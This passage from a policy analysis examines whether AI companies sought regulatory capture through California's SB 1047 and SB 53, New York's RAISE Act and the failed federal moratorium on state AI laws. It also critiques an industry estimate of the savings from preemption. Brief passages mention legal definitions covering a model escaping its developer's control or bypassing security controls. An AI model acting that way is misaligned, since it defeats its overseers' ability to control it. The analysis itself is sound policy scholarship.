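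Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but did not say that any duty on developers was too costly or unsafe. By its own terms, the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

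OpenAI's federal alternative to SB 1047 had little substance. The company praised voluntary commitments and endorsed three bills in Congress, which by its own description would have supported the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded education. None of the bills, as described, would have required OpenAI to test a model or admit an auditor, although Altman had asked the Senate for both requirements in 2023. Because he had asked Congress rather than a state, opposing SB 1047 was formally consistent with his request, but in practice OpenAI was opposing the only binding version of those requirements that was close to becoming law.

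### Whether it would have hurt startups

The capture argument came mostly from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel, so the rules would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". The firm disclosed in the letter that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. It also argued that the bill's burden on interstate commerce outweighed any benefit to California, the kind of challenge the Supreme Court left open in the pork case.

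Supporters of the bill usually replied that its thresholds exempted nearly all startups. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million figure "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies often spent more than that on training. As evidence, it cited several that had raised more than $100 million, but raising that much is not the same as spending it on the computation for one model. The letter named three existing models above even the lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which belonged to Google, Meta and OpenAI.

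The letter's point about growth was better. The computation used to train AI models was increasing about fourfold each year, and the letter cited export controls from the 1990s whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. A threshold set only in operations would have become outdated in the same way, but for SB 1047 to apply, the training also had to cost more than $100 million. If a run of just over 10²⁶ operations cost $110 million and computing prices then halved, the same run would cost $55 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

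Some of the firm's other objections were fair when it made them, but the bill's final text fixed the problems within weeks. The firm had complained that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, that the shutdown duty covered models outside the developer's control, and that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public records requests.

Despite its thresholds, the bill could have hurt startups that rely on open-weight models. A startup that builds on Llama pays nothing to train the underlying model and would have had no duties under the bill, but it depends on Meta to release the next version. If Meta had held back for fear of liability, the startup might have had to buy access from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American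 ones within a year of the bill passing. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) also warned of serious harm to open source. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because it depends on how much legal risk Meta would have accepted.

Critics also said that Dan Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored it, and advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a startup selling AI safety tools, which critics said would gain business from mandatory audits. In July 2024 he said he would give up his stake. The conflict of interest was a reason to examine the audit clause closely, but it was weak evidence of regulatory capture, because Gray Swan was not one of the developers the bill would have regulated and the opponents' financial interest was far larger.

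### Why the large developers fought it

In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm profits from a costly rule only if the rule raises its small competitors' costs sufficiently more than its own. SB 1047 could not meet this condition because it exempted the small competitors and so had no direct effect on their costs. The theory of raising rivals' costs therefore predicts that covered companies would oppose the bill, as most of them did. They could plausibly have gained only indirectly, if the bill had led Meta to retreat from open models. OpenAI and Google sold access to closed models and would have been well placed to benefit from such a retreat, but they still opposed the bill.

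Liability probably explains much of the opposition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that the companies feared it. The paperwork would have been cheap for a company spending $100 million on one training run, and OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks similar to the required protocol. But they could revise or ignore those voluntary frameworks without legal consequences. Under SB 1047, ignoring the protocol would have been a violation, and the potential damages would have grown with the harm. Large companies with many users would have been the most exposed.

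Concern about liability explains Meta's opposition better than OpenAI's, because Meta raised the issue itself and OpenAI's letter did not mention it. It cannot explain Anthropic's position, because Anthropic wanted the bill to centre on liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic told Newsom that the burden was feasible "for companies like ours". The bill may also have given Anthropic an advantage over competitors, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company confident that its protocol was the best would have less to fear from that comparison, and its rivals might have to spend more to catch up.

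Anthropic's requests only weakly support the suspicion that it wanted to burden others. It asked that the state agency be allowed to raise the thresholds, so that the law would cover fewer models over time, and it proposed a higher minimum for fine-tuning than the one in the July text. A company trying to keep out newcomers would have wanted the law to cover more models. But Anthropic also asked the legislature to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, which might have helped smaller customers. The final bill did not include that section.

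Musk's motives are the hardest to determine. Shortly before the Assembly vote, he backed the bill, calling it a "tough call" that would "make some people upset" (Fortune, 2024). The bill would have covered xAI once it trained a large enough model, but it would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, which is enough to explain his support, though he may also have had a commercial motive.

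This record contradicts the claim that large companies wanted SB 1047 as a barrier to entry. The claim that companies weaken rules is better supported, because Anthropic helped narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. The amended bill was still demanding enough that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not want it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators after the amendments that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill.

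### Newsom's veto

On 29 September 2024 Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He said any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

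The objection about size conflicts with the one about startups, because covering dangerous small models would most obviously mean regulating the developers that SB 1047 exempted, which Andreessen Horowitz would have disliked even more. Newsom's preference for judging systems by their use is closer to what IBM, Microsoft and Google had already asked for. That approach is weak against the harms this bill addressed, because a general model has no fixed use, and someone seeking help with a biological weapon would not deploy it in a setting that regulators had labelled high-risk.

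Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also dismissed the view that there was no problem to solve.

It is difficult to call Newsom's veto capture by the bill's opponents. They got the outcome they had lobbied for, and CalChamber thanked him for it. His veto letter opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he had the industry's importance to the state in mind. But prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, and he could have shared their doubts without pressure from companies. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the lobbying changed his decision, and the public record contains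 none. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom enlisted a group of experts to help draft new guardrails, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047.

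## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the charge against Anthropic

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, left out most of the provisions that large developers had opposed in SB 1047. It requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of using regulation in a way that damaged startups. Critics on the left complained instead that the law required little of big companies beyond what they were already doing. New York's RAISE Act is a better test of that complaint, because both houses of the legislature passed a strict bill before the governor rewrote it.

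### What SB 53 requires

A company's duties under SB 53 depend on how much computation it uses to train a model and on its annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

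The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Harm from information that people could find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in the value of a company's shares.

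A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and give public reasons within 30 days for any material change
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally
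- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

A frontier developer with less revenue only has to publish a basic report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but this protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents.

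Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it, although an employee it punished for speaking up could still sue.

### Who asked for what

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules. Companies' risk assessments of models they use internally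 became confidential, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter sent to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf on 11 August, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law once it had signed either the EU's code of practice under the AI Act or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with a federal centre on testing its models, so the proposal would have made it compliant with little further effort. But Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear, which counts against the exclusion claim.

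The final law gave OpenAI a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of California's, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A company that chooses the federal standard and then violates it also violates the state law.

Most of the open opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In a letter, the groups objected to the bill's revenue threshold, among other things. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing China's DeepSeek, and quoted the expert group Newsom had set up after his veto, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Like Newsom's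 similar objection to SB 1047, this argument implied that startups should be regulated too. But the groups may have wanted a reason to oppose the bill more than they wanted to extend it to startups, since in the same letter they called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive.

Meta had written against SB 1047, but the committee's summary of positions on SB 53 does not list Meta on either side. The only developer in the summary is Anthropic, which backed the bill. Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. The audits had already been removed by then, and Anthropic did not ask the legislature to restore them in its letter. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

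### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real. He described current AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said that he was deeply afraid. His request was fairly modest. He wanted people to say what worried them about AI, such as jobs, mental health or systems with the wrong goals, and to force companies like his to publish data on it.

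Sacks responded on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

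Dario Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and supported it to protect startups. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He preferred a federal standard but did not want to wait for Congress, the same position Anthropic had taken during the debate over SB 1047.

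Clark's speech is weak evidence of capture, though it is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders talk about fear. Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks before Clark published the speech, and Clark asked for disclosure, which would be an odd thing to seek by frightening people if he wanted to shut out competitors. His remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" could support suspicion because it suggests that he expected stronger rules later, but he didn't say what they should be or whom they should cover.

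The charge about a "regulatory frenzy" combines different kinds of legislation. According to MultiState, the bills that multiplied in 2025 were about algorithmic discrimination and placed duties on any organisation that used AI tools. Those bills could well have burdened startups. But SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models, so supporting it does not make Anthropic responsible for the discrimination bills.

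Amodei's reply has problems too. He overstated the exemption, because a frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish basic reports, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. His point about customers applies only to some startups. Anthropic would lose business by hurting the companies that buy its models, but it might gain by hurting the few that train competing ones.

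### Whom the cost would fall on

The fixed-cost argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose, hypothetically, that the full set of duties costs a large frontier developer $5 million a year whatever its size:

| Annual revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (exempt from the full duties) | close to nothing | close to 0% |
| Just over $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
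| $7 billion | $5 million | 0.07% |
| $65 billion | $5 million | 0.008% |

The $7 billion row matches the annualized revenue Amodei gave for Anthropic in his reply. A company at the $500 million threshold would spend 130 times as large a share of its revenue as a company with $65 billion, so Sacks is right that fixed costs favour giants. But the startup in the first row would have spent 10 percent of its revenue on compliance only if there were no exemption. Under the exemption, it pays for just the basic duties if it has trained a frontier model, and nothing if it hasn't. The disadvantage falls on companies that have recently grown past $500 million in revenue, which are no longer startups in any usual sense.

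The revenue threshold seems unlikely to keep many companies from growing. A company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in sales and take on $5 million in costs, which could in theory be a reason to stay below the threshold. But a fast-growing AI company would pass through that range in days or weeks. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that crosses the threshold in March has until January to prepare.

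A revenue test favors challengers that have plenty of funding but no revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which people in the industry believe is doing large training runs without any revenue. Under SB 53 it would owe the basic duties at most. If Anthropic had wanted to burden the newcomers most likely to catch up with it, a test based on spending would have suited that aim much better. The revenue test is a weakness for safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales.

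SB 53 is also less of a threat to open-weight developers than SB 1047 was. It has no shutdown duty and does not forbid the release of a risky model, so a company can give away its model's parameters as long as it publishes the required documents. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's open model appears to be outside the law unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. It is less clear how far the original developer remains responsible for what others do with the model. The trade groups asked the legislature to say that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, but the final text does not say this.

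The better argument for Sacks is that legislators could lower the thresholds later. They wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them, and its recommendations must keep the large-developer category for "well-resourced" companies. Legislators also removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Startups therefore have some protection against a change made without new legislation, but legislators could still pass a law that covers them. Anthropic has so far supported the exemption. Sacks's accusation would look much stronger if the company later lobbied to lower the thresholds.

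### How New York's bill changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It barred developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState summarises as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Transformer, safety plans had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked. California only requires developers to describe their approach and follow it.

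NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, two industry groups, had unsuccessfully lobbied the legislature against the RAISE Act. By November tech groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill with legislators after it passes and before signing it. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53. The American Prospect found that her version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models.

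Legislators at first refused to accept this. In December they reached a deal that strengthened Hochul's proposal but committed them to rewrite the law the next year, largely in line with California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

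| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs, including over $5 million on one model | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

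The penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the similarity between the two laws when it wrote that the amendments made them nearly indistinguishable in their effect. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point to New York's shorter reporting deadline and to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Developers will pay for the office through fees, according to BillTrack50. California has no equivalent to this office, which could make New York's law stricter without going back to the legislature.

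Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with Andrew Gounardes, blamed pressure from big technology companies for Hochul's rewrite, Fox News reported. The chronology supports him, but sources told Transformer that Hochul's changes went beyond what the local industry's lobbying group, Tech:NYC, was asking for, and that the group had preferred some of the original wording to SB 53's. One of them saw little difference between signing her version and vetoing the bill, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. So Hochul probably had reasons of her own, which may have included wanting one standard for both states.

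This is still better evidence of companies weakening a law than anything in the history of SB 1047. New York's strict version had passed both houses, which undercuts the common defence of a mild law, that a strict one could never have passed. Policy moved toward what the industry wanted after the industry had lobbied for a change, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires proof that the lobbying caused the move, and that proof is missing. The evidence also concerns trade groups more than Anthropic, which, like OpenAI, voiced support when Hochul signed, according to IAPP.

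### Whether the laws ask for anything new

Anthropic supplied the best evidence for the left's complaint. It wrote to California's legislature that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". According to the law's findings, publishing safety frameworks was also already standard practice among the major developers. If so, Anthropic earned credit for supporting regulation that would cost it very little.

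Anthropic answered that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This is a reasonable argument, and the law does make voluntary promises binding, since a large developer can now be fined for ignoring its own framework. But the state cannot fine a company for adopting a weak framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A $1 million fine is also small for Anthropic, which was taking in that much about every 75 minutes when its revenue was $7 billion a year.

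The startup exemption does not protect large rivals that disclose less than Anthropic, and a law modelled on Anthropic's practice could raise their costs. Anthropic came close to saying that it would benefit in this way when it praised the bill for "creating a level playing field". The expense would hardly matter to companies of that size, but having to publish an unflattering risk assessment might.

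The claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to avoid something stricter is harder to support. Anthropic endorsed the bill after the audit requirement had been removed, but the committee's analysis does not say that the company asked for the removal, and a year later Amodei was urging Congress to consider independent audits. Newsom had also vetoed the stricter SB 1047, so he might not have signed a tougher bill in 2025.

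### Compliance since January 2026

Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance plan on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model.

Outsiders can compare such plans, but they cannot use California's public records law to obtain incident reports, whistleblower reports or the summaries on internal use. From January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, California must publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints, with the companies' names removed. The public will therefore have difficulty telling whether a particular company reported an incident on time unless the company or the state discloses it.

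In August 2026, after cybersecurity incidents of its own, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would fill a gap in SB 53. If a model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the break-in would usually not count as a critical safety incident, partly because legislators narrowed the definition in 2025 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

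A year earlier, OpenAI had asked California to accept its other commitments in place of the state's rules. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the industry's change of tone. "You can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote, as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's new request to toughen the law came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether the changes could still pass. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the changes failed to pass, a promise that would have made its request easier to believe.

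## The ten-year moratorium and the arguments for national or state rules

Four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which would have stopped California from enforcing any such law for ten years. The bill's AI provision, usually called the moratorium, would have suspended state and local AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place, and several of the largest technology companies wanted it.

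### How the ban entered the budget bill and left it

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated the moratorium at a hearing in May 2025, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The House version targeted state laws that single out AI, but not those that treat it like any other technology. It would have blocked laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) and algorithmic discrimination, among others, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

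Republicans were passing the package through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is meant for measures that affect the federal budget. A ban on state laws does not obviously qualify by itself. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants, so a state that regulated AI would risk losing its grant money. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, praised the committee for "threading the budgetary needle". Attaching a condition to grants also lets Congress avoid the rule, applied in the sports betting case, that it may not give orders to state legislatures. Hung (2026) examines that rule as one of the constitutional problems the moratorium raised.

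Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. She abandoned the deal during the overnight voting session. With Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, she proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted against removal.

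The vote margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike the provision because its supporters had nothing to gain from a losing vote once the compromise had failed. The five-year version had momentum until Blackburn withdrew, as Caitlin Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

Supporters tried again that autumn, and in late November members of Congress were considering adding preemption to the annual defence authorisation bill, which CFO Dive described as must-pass. On 2 December S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a moratorium either in that bill or through an executive order. The defence-bill attempt also failed, as Jared Hayden notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a study for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Trump signed an executive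 order against state AI laws on 11 December.

Both times, supporters hoped to pass preemption as part of a larger bill that Congress wanted for other reasons. Congress often legislates this way, but this approach also meant supporters would not have needed to win a vote on preemption alone.

### Who asked for preemption and who opposed it

On 13 March 2025, before the House acted, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary federal partnership with AI companies in a submission to the White House. The government would learn about the models' risks and capabilities. The companies would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

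OpenAI's proposal was narrower than the moratorium, since it covered one kind of state law and only the companies that took part. It offered startups the same protection as large developers. But OpenAI described participation as "purely voluntary", so it was asking for relief from binding state laws without accepting a binding federal duty. Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for compulsory tests and audits. As evidence of the burden of state regulation, OpenAI cited 781 AI-related state bills, a much wider category than the laws it wanted to preempt.

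Google also asked the White House for preemption, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, when Congress took it up. David Sacks supported it from inside the White House. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) named Altman, Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey of the defence company Anduril among the ban's supporters.

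Some support came from outside the industry. Americans for Tax Reform backed the Senate version. In January 2026, after both attempts had failed, its president, Grover Norquist, and other free-market advocates signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). The letter urged Congress to preempt state laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national approach.

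Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* article in June 2025, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz reported. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". He wanted Congress and the White House to write a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic already published much of what such a standard would probably require, so his alternative would have required little change from the company. Still, he defended states' power to regulate his own company when its main competitors wanted that power suspended.

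### The case for one national rule

States define the same products differently, so a company that operates nationally has to work out which of its products each law covers. In *The State of State AI*, a study for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found that chatbots had the most fragmented definitions in 2025. Maine's law covers any software that simulates human conversation, while California's covers companion chatbots and exempts customer service bots. New York's definition of a companion adds features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions. A retailer's customer service bot might therefore need a disclosure in Maine but fall outside California's companion law.

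Differences like these are a nuisance, but contradictory rules are worse. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel on 1 December 2026, he gave the example of online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A company may have no good way of obeying both requirements. The frontier safety laws do not conflict like this, because a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident has also met California's.

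These costs are hardest on small companies, since a startup selling hiring software in twenty states may have no lawyer to follow their legislatures. Schruers warned that some services could withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Sacks's fixed-cost argument applies here too, and it is stronger against laws on businesses that use AI than against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which mostly do not apply to startups. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cited a projection that Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which had not yet taken effect, would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion.

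Another objection to state rules is that the largest states can end up setting them for the whole country. Few AI companies can afford to leave California, and many will find it simplest to follow its rules everywhere. People in other states then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out, and since the Supreme Court's pork decision they would have trouble challenging such rules in court. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) argues similarly that the risk of lawsuits in one unavoidable state can spread nationwide. The objection is serious, but it is hard to combine with the complaint about a patchwork, because companies that apply California's law across the country are following one rule rather than fifty.

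Probably the best argument for federal control of frontier models is that the relevant national security expertise sits in federal agencies, a point OpenAI had already made against SB 1047. In its 2025 submission, the company added that those agencies could test models at secure sites, and that state laws could burden American companies but not their Chinese competitors, against whom they are harder to enforce. These arguments support a federal testing programme, but they have little to do with state laws on deepfakes or therapy chatbots, which the moratorium would also have suspended.

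Supporters had to justify stopping the states before Congress had written any rules. CCIA described the moratorium as a "temporary coordination mechanism" that would give Congress time to write national rules while companies continued to deploy AI. Americans for Tax Reform pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, answered that well-designed preemption is narrow and often comes with strong federal protections. Blocking state regulation also differs from blocking a tax because it can leave residents exposed to harmful products, not just reduce state revenue. The moratorium also set no deadline for Congress to act, and companies content with having no rules would have had less reason to help write them.

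### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, while the defence bill was under discussion, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, enough to send every adult citizen a $2,500 cheque.

The smaller part of the estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. A CCIA report had found that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and he assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent productivity gain, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He gave no evidence for the 20 percent, and he also assumed that competition would make contractors pass on all their savings.

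The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. Wagener used this forecast and assumed that the gain would build up gradually from $47 billion in 2026. He counted 17.3 percent of each year's gain as federal revenue and added up the ten years.

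Wagener multiplied correctly but made the wrong comparison. He used the Congressional Budget Office's baseline forecast for the economy without preemption, then added Penn Wharton's entire projected gain from AI to get the economy with preemption. This attributes all of AI's contribution to GDP to preemption and implies that AI would add nothing for ten years if states kept their laws. Wagener himself wrote only that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

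Kent Smetters, who directed the Penn Wharton study, made a preliminary estimate that AI as a whole would improve the federal budget by about $400 billion over ten years, according to the Concord Coalition. Removing state laws could not plausibly bring in more tax revenue than AI itself. CCIA did not specify what share of AI's gains state laws would prevent, which a usable estimate requires. If the share were 10 percent, the extra tax revenue would be $56 billion on Wagener's figures and about $40 billion on Smetters's. At 1 percent, it would be about $6 billion and $4 billion, respectively.

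The revenue gain from AI is very uncertain. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found that federal revenue in 2030 would hardly change if AI raised growth slowly, but would rise by $216 billion if growth were rapid, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Wagener's figure for that year, $47 billion, may therefore be too low, but that would not make his estimate of preemption's effect any better.

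He had produced a much lower figure six months earlier. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published while the moratorium was before Congress, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. That version had higher contract savings, at $65 billion, and much lower tax revenue, at $204 billion. The tax figure rose mainly because the first version assumed a constant gain of $120 billion a year and the second assumed a gain that grew. Neither calculation uses information about what state laws require or what they cost to obey.

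### The case for state rules

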